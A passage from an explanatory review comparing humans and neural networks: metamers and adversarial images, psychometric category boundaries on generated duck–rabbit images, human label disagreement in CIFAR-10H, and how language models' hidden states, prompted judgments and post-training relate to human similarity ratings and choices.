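The improvement wasn't guaranteed, because adversarial images and metamers expose opposite failures. An adversarial image changes the network's answer even though people still see the same object, while a metamer leaves the network's activity unchanged even though people no longer see the object. A network could learn to ignore everything people ignore and still ignore other features they need to recognize objects.

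The degree of robustness to adversarial images did not explain the improvement. Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated with how well people recognized the final-layer metamers (0.73), but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognized one version's metamers much better than the other's.

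Across the 26 networks, a layer's Brain-Score result for V1, V2, V4 or IT did not correlate significantly with how well people recognized its metamers, after correction for multiple tests. These scores varied little between networks, which would limit any correlation.

A newer test qualifies the benefit of adversarial training. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images using a generator trained on natural images. The search keeps the activity of one category unit, such as the unit for "cup", close to a reference value while moving the activity in an earlier stage as far as possible from its original pattern. The earlier stage can be the pixels or a middle or deep layer.

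Twenty-five people and a set of other networks classified the resulting images into 12 categories. When the search changed the pixels as much as possible, images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognize than images from a standard one. When the search changed a deep layer instead, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognize and the standard network's became easier.

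A metamer matches the activity of a whole layer, whereas this search only approximately preserves the activity of one unit, which fell by an average of 34% in an initial check with the robust network. The generator also favors natural-looking images. Feather and colleagues avoided that constraint because it can hide how far a network's metamers are from anything people would recognize.

### Metamers made for several networks at once

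Like people, other networks usually failed to recognize late-layer metamers. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well people recognized the metamers and how well other networks did. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that recognizing objects doesn't require ignoring it.

If so, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognize, because each network responds to some changes that don't affect the others. In the two-pixel example, a second network might have a unit that subtracts the right pixel from the left. The photograph (3, 1) gives 4 in the first network and 2 in the second, and no other pair of pixel values gives both.

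Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this idea on groups of up to four networks. Their program cycles through the networks, adjusting the image for ten steps on each. A group of four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, produced recognizable metamers even from layers about 80% of the way through each network. The paper reports an average accuracy of 42% for late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

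That accuracy is for about 25 other networks, not people. Given the correlation found in 2023, people would probably do better on these images too, but Lukas and colleagues didn't test this. The method also failed for ordinary vision transformers, a newer kind of network that compares the parts of an image with one another. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks recognized them poorly.

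People might also have idiosyncrasies, in which case unrecognizable metamers could be a normal feature of any recognition system. Researchers can't check this directly, because making metamers for a person would require access to that person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design considerably reduced the idiosyncrasies of networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to be idiosyncratic to the same degree.

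### Adversarial images in the brain and in AlexNet

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, asked whether people and AlexNet each represent images as similar when they recognize the same object in them. They chose 40 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly with over 99% confidence and made two altered images for each. One looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. The other was the photograph with a little added noise. People still recognized the object in it, but AlexNet's top answer was wrong.

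If internal similarities follow recognition, the brain should represent the slightly altered photographs more like the originals than it does the noise images, and at least some late layers of AlexNet should do the reverse. The researchers scanned three people, one of them an author of the study. For each brain area and each layer, they made one table of dissimilarities for the 40 photographs and one for each set of altered images. They correlated the photographs' table with each of the other two.

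In all three people, the table for the photographs matched the one for the slightly altered photographs better than the one for the noise images. This was true in V1 to V4 and in the lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. In AlexNet, the slightly altered photographs also matched better in layers 1 to 6, and the difference was not significant in layer 7. The noise images matched better only in layer 8, the output. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognition is consistent with representation in the brain but not in AlexNet.

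The comparison between the brain and AlexNet is not quite even. The slightly altered photographs have nearly the same pixels as the originals, and people recognize the same objects in them, so a brain area that responded only to simple visual features would give the same result. In AlexNet, pixel similarity and recognition predict opposite results. To show that similarity in brain responses follows recognition, the researchers would need images that people put in the same category despite very different pixels.

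AlexNet's layer 7 must also contain the information the network uses to choose its answers, because layer 8 calculates its category scores from weighted sums of layer 7's activity. RSA can miss this information if it makes up a small part of the overall activity, as happened with the hard feature in the small networks. RSA also compares the arrangement within one set of images with the arrangement within another, so it doesn't measure how close each noise image is to its own photograph.

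The brain result is therefore weaker evidence about human recognition than it seems, but the AlexNet result clearly shows that representational similarity can wrongly predict a network's answers. Someone who had only the tables for layers 1 to 6 would expect AlexNet to label the slightly altered photographs correctly and fail on the noise.

### Do artificial images matter?

People rarely see images like these outside an experiment, so a critic can question whether a model's answers to them matter. A program that can adjust thousands of pixels may find failures even in a model that agrees with people on almost everything else. People may also be guessing, especially if they have to choose a category for an image that looks like noise.

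A 2023 result supports the critic. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people recognized a network's final-layer metamers and how accurate the network was on unfamiliar kinds of images (−0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another). Knowing how well people recognize a network's metamers would therefore be little help in choosing one to classify sketches or blurred photographs.

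Artificial images can still reveal which rule a system follows. In the earlier four-item example, two observers agreed on all four tested items but disagreed about a very blue object. Their disagreement shows that they follow different rules, even if no such object exists outside the test. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a network similar to people should behave like them in unnatural conditions as well as ordinary ones.

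This reply is strongest when people give a definite answer. If people see a clear 7 and a network confidently detects a 3, they must be using different rules. An image that looks like noise is also informative if people can answer that it contains no digit, as they could in the MNIST experiment. Such an image is less informative when people have to pick one of 16 categories, although accuracy near chance still shows that they don't recognize the object.

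Golan and colleagues call natural images necessary but insufficient for testing models. VGG-16 is the best of their models at predicting how people will judge another ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, but its low score on controversial images is a reason not to assume that it relies on the same features as people.

Unfamiliar but natural images, such as photographs taken in unusual conditions, fall between these two cases. The 2020 study did not test whether a model's score on controversial images predicts its agreement with people on such photographs. Researchers could test this by searching large collections for natural photographs on which models disagree, as Golan and colleagues suggest, and asking people to classify them.

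## Ambiguous images and the placing of category boundaries

To compare people and models on borderline images, researchers have to measure how often people give each answer and where their usual answer changes.

### The psychometric function

Psychophysics, the study of how stimuli relate to perception, has a standard method for this. An experimenter makes a series of images that change gradually from one category to another, such as from duck to rabbit, and asks people to choose between the two. The psychometric function gives the probability of one of the answers at each step. A common form is:

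P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − PSE)])

Here α is the position in the series, from 0 for pure duck to 1 for pure rabbit. The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the observer's decision boundary, the α at which both answers are equally likely. Sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the PSE, which is β/4 for this function. With a sensitivity of 6, moving 0.01 toward rabbit near the boundary raises the share of "rabbit" answers by about 6 percentage points.

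Suppose a person has a PSE of 0.48 and a sensitivity of 6, and a model has a PSE of 0.42 and a sensitivity of 8.

| α | Person answers "rabbit" | Model answers "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 13% | 35% |
| 0.45 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 93% |
| 0.60 | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.70 | 99% | over 99% |

On a test with only images at 0.30 and 0.70, the person and the model would give the same answer about 98% of the time. At 0.45 they would agree only 42% of the time, because the person usually answers "duck" and the model usually answers "rabbit". Their usual answers differ for every image between 0.42 and 0.48. If they differed only in sensitivity, they would have the same usual answer to every image but give it at different rates.

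The model could match the person exactly with two changes to its readout and none to its representation. Its β is 32 and the person's is 24, so multiplying its score, β(α − PSE), by 0.75 gives it the person's sensitivity. Subtracting 1.44 from the result then moves its boundary from 0.42 to the person's 0.48.

### Ducks, rabbits and eight classifiers

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured such curves for people and for eight networks trained on ImageNet. They made the images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The program uses CLIP to turn a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers mixed the embeddings of two prompts:

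embedding(α) = (1 − α) × embedding of "a duck" + α × embedding of "a rabbit"

The study used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Ten random starting points for each combination gave 300 images. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit".

ImageNet has two classes of duck and three of rabbit or hare. For each image, the researchers averaged a network's probabilities within each group, then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. They used the result as the probability that the network would answer "rabbit" and drew 19 random answers to simulate 19 participants.

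The researchers repeated the experiment with another 20 people, using images of elephants and rabbits. The table shows averages over the six guidance settings, calculated from the study's results.

| Observer | Duck–rabbit boundary | Duck–rabbit sensitivity | Elephant–rabbit boundary | Elephant–rabbit sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| AlexNet | 0.43 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 5.8 |
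| ResNet-50 | 0.43 | 7.7 | 0.49 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 0.44 | 7.6 | 0.46 | 6.5 |
| CORnet-S | 0.41 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 6.7 |

On the duck–rabbit images, all eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier in the series than people did, at every guidance setting. All except AlexNet also had sharper transitions than people on average. CORnet-S, which was built to do well on Brain-Score, was somewhat closer to people in sensitivity than most of the other classifiers, but its boundary was the second furthest from the human one. Hu and colleagues conclude that CORnet-S was not substantially more human-like.

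The classifiers could tell the two animals apart. Seven of them correctly labeled all 120 images generated from the unmixed prompts, and AlexNet missed one. The larger number of rabbit classes doesn't explain the shift either, because the researchers averaged the scores within each group. Summing them would have raised the rabbit score relative to the other animal's and made the shift larger.

The boundaries on the elephant–rabbit images were closer together, and AlexNet's leaned towards "elephant". ViT-B/16's boundary was the closest to people's on the first pair of animals and the furthest from people's on the second. A model's boundary for one pair of categories may therefore be a poor predictor of its boundary for another.

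People's boundaries were also closer to the midpoint of the series, but this doesn't make them more correct, because an α of 0.5 is halfway between two text embeddings and the resulting picture may not be half duck and half rabbit. The difference between people's boundaries and the classifiers' doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies.

The sensitivity results are less secure. Most of the reported 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity lie entirely below their estimates, so the exact figures are doubtful. On the elephant–rabbit images, several classifiers were less sensitive than people at the two highest guidance settings. The comparison also treats the probability a network assigns to an answer as how often it would give that answer, although an ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. Fatigue or lapses of attention could flatten a person's curve but not a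 network's.

Hu and colleagues did not measure representational geometry, so their study cannot show whether a model with a more human-like geometry has a more human-like boundary. They also leave open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated images.

### CIFAR-10H and training on human disagreement

Researchers can also study borderline cases by asking many people to label the same photograph. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) for the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. They collected 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, or about 51 per photograph, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognize.

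Networks usually learn from a single label per image. Peterson and colleagues instead trained them to reproduce the whole distribution of human answers by minimizing the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(sum over categories of the human share × log of the model's probability)

Suppose 60% of people label a photograph "cat" and 40% label it "dog". A model that assigns those same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a model that assigns 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog" has a cross-entropy of 1.85, even though both models' top answer is "cat".

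The researchers trained eight network designs on the human distributions and, separately, on single labels. Training on the distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical animals and vehicles. The networks' second choices also matched people's more often. They became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

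Another comparison shows that the human information helped beyond the effect of softer labels. An already trained VGG network had a cross-entropy with the human answers of 0.54 after further training on single labels and 0.34 after further training on the human distributions. Mixup, which softens labels by blending pairs of images and their labels, reached 0.47. Cross-entropy with the correct labels was about 0.2 in all three cases, so a test based only on correct labels would hardly have distinguished the networks.

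### Predicting human answers from fixed representations

The training above could change both the representation and the readout. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, used the same human answers but kept each network's representation fixed and varied the readout. Their simplest readout measures the distance d from an image to a category's prototype, which is the average representation of that category's members. The probability of each answer is then proportional to:

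exp(−γd²)

The only parameter fitted to human data was γ, which controls how decisive the answers are, so this is close to a direct test of whether a network's own geometry predicts human category choices. For both AlexNet and DenseNet, the geometry predicted these choices less well than the network's ordinary output probabilities did.

Readouts that could also reweight the dimensions of the representation, or move the prototypes, did better than the output probabilities. This suggests that the representations held information about human choices that their unadjusted distances did not reveal. But these readouts had the advantage of learning from human answers, and one no longer did better after a penalty for its number of fitted values. The representation mattered too, since those made of hand-designed edge features, or taken from a generative network trained without labels, predicted people's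 choices poorly with every readout.

An earlier study by the same group, *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), tested the effect of geometry more directly by adjusting a network's representations to fit human similarity judgments better. The adjustment improved predictions of people's category choices for the readouts that had predicted them worst. More human-like distances may therefore help most when the readout is too simple to correct the network's original distances.

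Neither study isolates borderline images. In CIFAR-10H, people gave the correct label 95% of the time on average, so the scores combine many easy photographs with fewer ambiguous ones.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, September 2026) compared eight models with people on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ contains small grayscale photographs of faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight expressions for each face. The models were versions of ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, trained on one label per image.

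The researchers first counted how often the people, and separately the eight models, were unanimous.

| | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 815 | 3,310 |
| People unanimous, models divided | 186 | 255 |
| People divided, models unanimous | 1,195 | 5,044 |
| People and models both divided | 1,376 | 1,391 |
| Agreement on whether the image is ambiguous | 61.34% | 47.01% |

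The last row counts images on which both groups were unanimous or both were divided, even if the two groups chose different labels. On 497 of the 1,376 FER+ images that divided both groups, most of the models gave the wrong label.

On 5,044 CIFAR-10H photographs, the models all gave the same answer and people did not. The models' answer was correct on all but eight of them. By accuracy alone, these would count among the models' best results.

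The 5,044 figure partly reflects the number of people asked, because one dissenting vote among 51 makes an image count as ambiguous. If each person answered wrongly at random 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on 36% of photographs, the share observed. Any eight of them would agree on 85%, close to the 83.5% on which the eight models agreed. This calculation is rough because real mistakes cluster on difficult photographs, but it shows that a fair comparison needs equal numbers of people and models.

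A graded measure avoids part of this problem. The entropy of a set of votes is 0 when they are unanimous and rises as they spread more evenly over the categories. Singh and Pakrashi scaled it to a maximum of 1. One dissenting vote among 51 gives about 0.04. The average for CIFAR-10H was 0.075, and most photographs with any disagreement fell well below that, so many of the 5,044 probably had only one dissenter.

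The match was still weak in the graded comparison. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Noise in the human votes, especially with ten or fewer votes per face, would lower these correlations somewhat.

High model confidence did not reliably indicate that people agreed. The models' average confidence exceeded 0.95 on 84% of CIFAR-10H photographs. The average entropy of human votes on those photographs was 0.057, about three quarters of the average for the whole collection.

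### Agreement among models and the uncertainty of one model

A group of models can be unanimous even if every one of them is unsure, and divided even if every one of them is confident. Suppose eight models classify a photograph into one of ten categories:

| Probabilities given by the models | Votes | Entropy of the votes | Average entropy within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight give 60% to "cat", 40% to "dog" | 8 to 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
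| Four give 99% to "cat", four give 99% to "dog" | 4 to 4 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

If people split 60 to 40 between "cat" and "dog", each model in the first row matches them perfectly. The count of unanimous images would still show a mismatch, because all eight models give "cat" as their top answer. This could be true of some of the 5,044 photographs.

In Singh and Pakrashi's data, human disagreement correlated slightly more strongly with the average entropy within a model (0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+) than with the models' votes (0.32 and 0.42). Neither measure reliably identified ambiguous photographs.

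Human votes have the same ambiguity. If each person labels a photograph once, a 60–40 split could come from people who are all unsure or from two confident groups. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, collected repeated judgments that help separate these cases. People rated how likely it was that a video frame came from an event such as a wedding. Different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.67. Five participants rated some of the frames again five months later, and their new ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with their old ones. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore reflect inconsistency within each person, although a real difference between individuals remains.

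### Teaching models where people disagree

A model can fail to match human disagreement because of how it was trained. AligNet brought networks' uncertainty closer to people's on odd-one-out judgments, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect for category choices (*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, 2025). They generated images of handwritten digits near the decision boundaries of neural networks, including some controversial stimuli for a pair of classifiers, and analyzed 116,715 answers from 246 people about nearly 20,000 of these images.

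People disagreed to some degree about more than half of the images, so the networks' boundaries were at least loosely related to human ones. But a VGG network's uncertainty barely tracked human disagreement across images (rank correlation 0.08). After the network was trained further on people's answers, the correlation on new images rose to 0.74, and the network still classified ordinary digits accurately.

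The initial 0.08 probably understates how well an ordinary network tracks what people find ambiguous, because Wei and colleagues made the images to be difficult for networks, which restricts the range of the networks' uncertainty. The 0.74 comes from images made the same way as the training images, so it may not carry over to photographs or other kinds of ambiguity.

Wei and colleagues also trained a separate version of the network for each participant. These versions predicted each person's answers about 5 percentage points better than the version trained on the whole group, mostly because they did better on images that people disagreed about. A single average boundary therefore misses some consistent differences between people.

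People may also be unsure whether they can recognize anything in a picture, which neither a two-choice task nor CIFAR-10H lets them report. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) asked 134 people to label cropped or corrupted pictures, each as one of ten mammals or as unrecognizable. It compared their answers with the outputs of five network designs using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With a standard method for letting the networks abstain, the distances were 0.09 to 0.26 on clear photographs and 0.58 to 0.67 on the cropped or corrupted ones. DenseNet was closest to people on the clear photographs and ConvNeXt on the others.

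### Measurements for a direct comparison

None of these studies measured geometry, error consistency and label distributions for the same models and then compared how well each predicted new borderline choices. That comparison would require two sets of images, one for scoring the models and one for testing the predictions. Using the same answers for both would unfairly favor label distributions, because they already measure the kind of behavior being predicted.

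To score representational geometry, researchers would record each model's activity for clear images of the relevant categories and collect human similarity judgments of the same images. They would compare the two without fitting the model to human data, since fitting can add the human structure that the test is meant to detect. Measuring error consistency requires many images that have a correct answer, and models of similar accuracy. To compare label distributions, researchers would need several dozen human answers per image and the probability the model assigns to each label.

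The test set should include gradual series for many pairs of categories, because the ranking of the classifiers differed between ducks and elephants. It should also include naturally ambiguous photographs, in case the results depend on how a program generates images. Each participant should judge some images more than once, to separate an individual's uncertainty from differences between people. Researchers could measure the distance between each model's PSE and the human PSE, and how well the model's probabilities match the human answers. The human ceiling would be how well one half of the participants predicts the other half.

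Eight models would be too few, because a rank correlation across eight has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The analysis should also include ordinary accuracy as a competing predictor, because more accurate models may score better on several of the measures at once. Researchers should test each model with its own readout and again with a new one trained only on clear images. If the new readout moves a model's boundary much closer to the human one while the representation stays fixed, the original mismatch came largely from the readout.

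## Language models whose internal similarities and answers differ

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers can compare the activity in its layers with human similarity judgments, as they do with vision networks. Because the model answers in words, they can also ask it which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, without having to add a readout. The same model can get two scores for agreement with people on the same items, and these scores sometimes differ widely.

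### Hidden activity and prompted judgments

To compare words inside a model, researchers feed in each word, record the activity in one layer (the word's hidden state), and calculate the cosine similarity between hidden states. A word's hidden state depends on the text around it, so researchers have to choose a context. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used four contexts in *From Associations to Activations*: 50 web sentences containing the word (averaging the results), a question about its meaning, and the instructions for each of two word tasks.

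The hidden states in a layer also tend to point in roughly the same direction, which makes all words look alike. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting the average hidden state. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

Researchers can instead prompt the model for a judgment. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that, like people, judge musical tones an octave apart to be especially similar. But the answers depend on how researchers ask. GPT-4 advised against stereotyping when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but when it only had to pair words with names, it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding, and "Ben" with office and salary.

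Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight models to measure how much the type of question affects the match between a model's answers and its hidden states. In one task, the model saw a noun and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. In the other, it saw only the noun and wrote five associations. The researchers counted two nouns as similar if the model responded to them with similar words, then used RSA to compare these similarities with those in the hidden states.

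Choices from a list matched the hidden states substantially better than free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the data each task produces. Over many trials, the list task presented every noun in the 5,000-word vocabulary as a possible match for every other noun, so the responses to any two nouns were easy to compare. Free associations could be any words, so two related nouns might share few of them. A poor match between a model's answers and its hidden states can therefore be partly due to the task.

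### Word similarity in 32 models

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) scored language models' hidden states and answers against the same human judgments. Each triplet has an anchor word and two candidates, and at least 17 people had judged which candidate is closer in meaning to the anchor. The researchers used the majority choice as the target and dropped ties, leaving 2,539 triplets. The average person matched the majority 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

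The 32 models had between 270 million and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Seventeen were base models, trained only to predict text. The other 15 had also been trained to follow users' requests, a step called instruction tuning.

For the hidden-state score, the researchers fed in each word separately and picked the candidate whose hidden state was more similar to the anchor's. They did this at layers throughout the network and reported the result from the best one. For the answers, they asked the instruction-tuned models which candidate was closer in meaning to the anchor and told them to reply with one word. The table gives the percentage of majority choices that each model matched, for some of the models.

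| Model (parameters) | Best layer, base model | Best layer, instruction-tuned | Answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion) | 67% | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | 67% | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2 (1 billion) | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 80% | 81% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 81% | 82% | 82% |
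| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 77% | 82% | 83% |

Model size had no consistent effect on the hidden-state scores. OpenELM-450M, a base model with 450 million parameters, matched the majority as often as the average person did. The answers improved sharply with size, and in these three families only the largest models' answers scored as well as their best layer. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model from another family, also scored about the same on both, with 78% for its answers and 77% for its best layer.

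Llama-3.1's answers and its best layer each missed the choice most people made on 18% of triplets, so they could disagree with each other on up to 36%. Some of the misses suggest that people may sometimes match words by association where models match them by type. Given "cat" as the anchor, most people picked "meow" over "rat", while the best layer of every base model picked "rat". For "dryer", people picked "lint" and the models picked "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues base this interpretation on a few selected examples.

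The hidden states also reflected human uncertainty poorly. If they reflected it well, the two candidates should be about equally similar to the anchor when people are evenly divided. But the correlation between how clearly the hidden states favored one candidate and how strongly people agreed was below 0.4 for models of every size.

### Why small models' answers fall short

The small models' hidden states contained the relevant information about the words. Cosine similarity in the best layer of the smallest Llama model matched the majority human answer 80% of the time, with no fitting to human answers. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favors the hidden states, but with this many triplets luck should add only a couple of percentage points, and the gap between this model's hidden states and its answers is 32 points.

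Most of the models followed the required format. Only 1% of the small Llama model's answers were invalid, yet it did no better than guessing. The OpenELM models, however, almost never gave a valid answer, so their score of zero doesn't show what similarities they would report.

A model can give one of the two permitted words without making the comparison. A model that always repeated the first candidate would never give an invalid answer, but would score about 50% when the order is random. Linhardt and colleagues found that the order of the candidates had a large effect on the smaller Qwen models. Most models scored close to zero with a shorter prompt that didn't ask for a single word, because their replies didn't fit the scoring scheme.

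The remaining explanation is the readout, meaning everything the model does between representing the words and writing an answer. In the hidden-state test, the researchers kept the words separate, calculated the similarities and picked the larger one, whereas a small model given a prompt has to do all of this itself. Open vision-language models may fail in a similar way, as their answers reflected little of the grouping found in comparable image encoders.

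We can't yet tell which step fails. Researchers could measure the model's hidden states for the three words inside the prompt. If the similarities between these states no longer match human similarities, processing the words together has disrupted the comparison. If they still match, the problem comes later. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt would also show whether the model had misunderstood the question.

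Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the hidden-state score may be an approximate upper limit on the score for answers, but their appendix contains a counterexample. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the best layer matched 71% of the majority choices, while the answers matched 80%. The researchers suggest that a model that can reason at length has less need for a representation from which the answer is easy to read. The model was also built on one trained mainly for mathematics, so reasoning may not be the cause.

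### Two measures from the same ratings

Some studies apply RSA to language models without looking at hidden states. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) compared how four models and 211 students rated 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcastic remarks and Gen Z slang, and half had been altered to remove the idiom, joke or other such feature.

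To measure direct agreement, the researchers averaged the ratings on each question over all the sentences in a category, then correlated people's 40 averages with a model's. For RSA, they calculated the distances between sentences from each sentence's ratings on the same 40 questions. Both measures therefore use elicited judgments rather than the model's internal activity.

The first prompt gave the models much the same instructions as the students received. The second added instructions to stay within the scale and justify each rating in a sentence.

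| Model | Direct agreement, first prompt | Direct agreement, second prompt | RSA, first prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

RSA was lower than direct agreement in every case except Llama with the first prompt. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations. That may be true, but these data can't establish it because both scores describe the same outputs.

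The two scores can differ because direct agreement averages over sentences, while RSA depends on the differences between them. Suppose people rate three jokes 2, 5 and 8 for funniness, and a model rates them 5, 2 and 8. Both average 5, but the people's distances between jokes and the model's have a correlation of −0.5. If a model rates every sentence 2 points too high on one question and 2 points too low on another, its averages are wrong even though all the distances between sentences are right. This second kind of error could explain why Llama scored higher on RSA with the first prompt.

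Random variation can also lower RSA more than it lowers direct agreement. If a model's ratings of individual sentences correlated with people's at 0.8 on every question, and the ratings were normally distributed and independent across questions, the distances computed from them would correlate at only about 0.8² = 0.64. Averaging over a category also removes some noise from the direct measure. RSA should therefore be compared with a human ceiling, the agreement between two groups of people, but the paper reports this as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another.

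Llama's RSA score fell from 0.49 to 0.19 when only the prompt changed. Its parameters were the same, so we can't use a single RSA score from prompted ratings to determine how similar its stored knowledge is to people's.

The effect of model size on this kind of RSA is also unclear. Bollepally and colleagues found no consistent improvement across three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. The models' similarity to people rose with size, but size explained only 16% of the variation, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models.

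### What post-training changes

Instruction tuning is a form of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. In the word-similarity study, it generally made hidden states more human-like. The Qwen models gained 11 to 14 percentage points, and Minitron-4B rose from 59% to 78%, while the Llama and OpenELM models hardly changed. Part of the gain could come from the input format, because context affects hidden states. The base models received each word alone, while the instruction-tuned models received it inside a chat-message template.

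Other studies find that post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioral experiments. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers gave a model the transcript and measured the probability it assigned to each person's response.

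Base models nearly always assigned higher probabilities to people's responses than their post-trained versions did. The average effect was small: 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning. But the gap has widened in newer models, from 0.02 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Post-trained models may be too confident in one answer, but Binz and colleagues found that this can't be the only cause, because the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's less well.

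Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a larger effect that depended on the situation. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games, such as bargaining over money. In each comparison, the better model was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices. They excluded pairs that gave unusable predictions.

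| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models also predicted people's decisions better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games (130 comparisons to 88), but base models did better from the second round on (169 to 13). Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training favors behavior people approve of. People often act roughly as theory recommends in a game played once, but after several rounds they also retaliate, bluff and return favors, and base models predict this behavior better.

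Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced agreement with people in every domain they examined, whereas the other study found exceptions. The two may disagree partly because they use different measures. Binz and colleagues' measure penalizes a model for being too confident, while a correlation can stay high even when the model's probabilities are too extreme, as long as they are in the right order.

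A model can have more human-like hidden states and still predict human choices less well. The word-similarity study looked for the best layer and scored it against the majority, using short lists of words and models with at most 9 billion parameters. The other two studies scored the model's final output against choices in experiments and games, mostly with different models. Post-training could make the similarities in a middle layer more human-like while also changing how the model turns them into answers. To test this, researchers would have to measure hidden states and answers in the same pairs of models on the same items.

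The effect also depends on the post-training objective. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model trained further on human responses from earlier experiments, predicted people's responses better even in experiments it hadn't been trained on. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for written replies. Training on human preferences alone did not make models' replies more human-like, but training on human-written replies brought them closer to people's replies in length and variety.

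### Learning values from feedback

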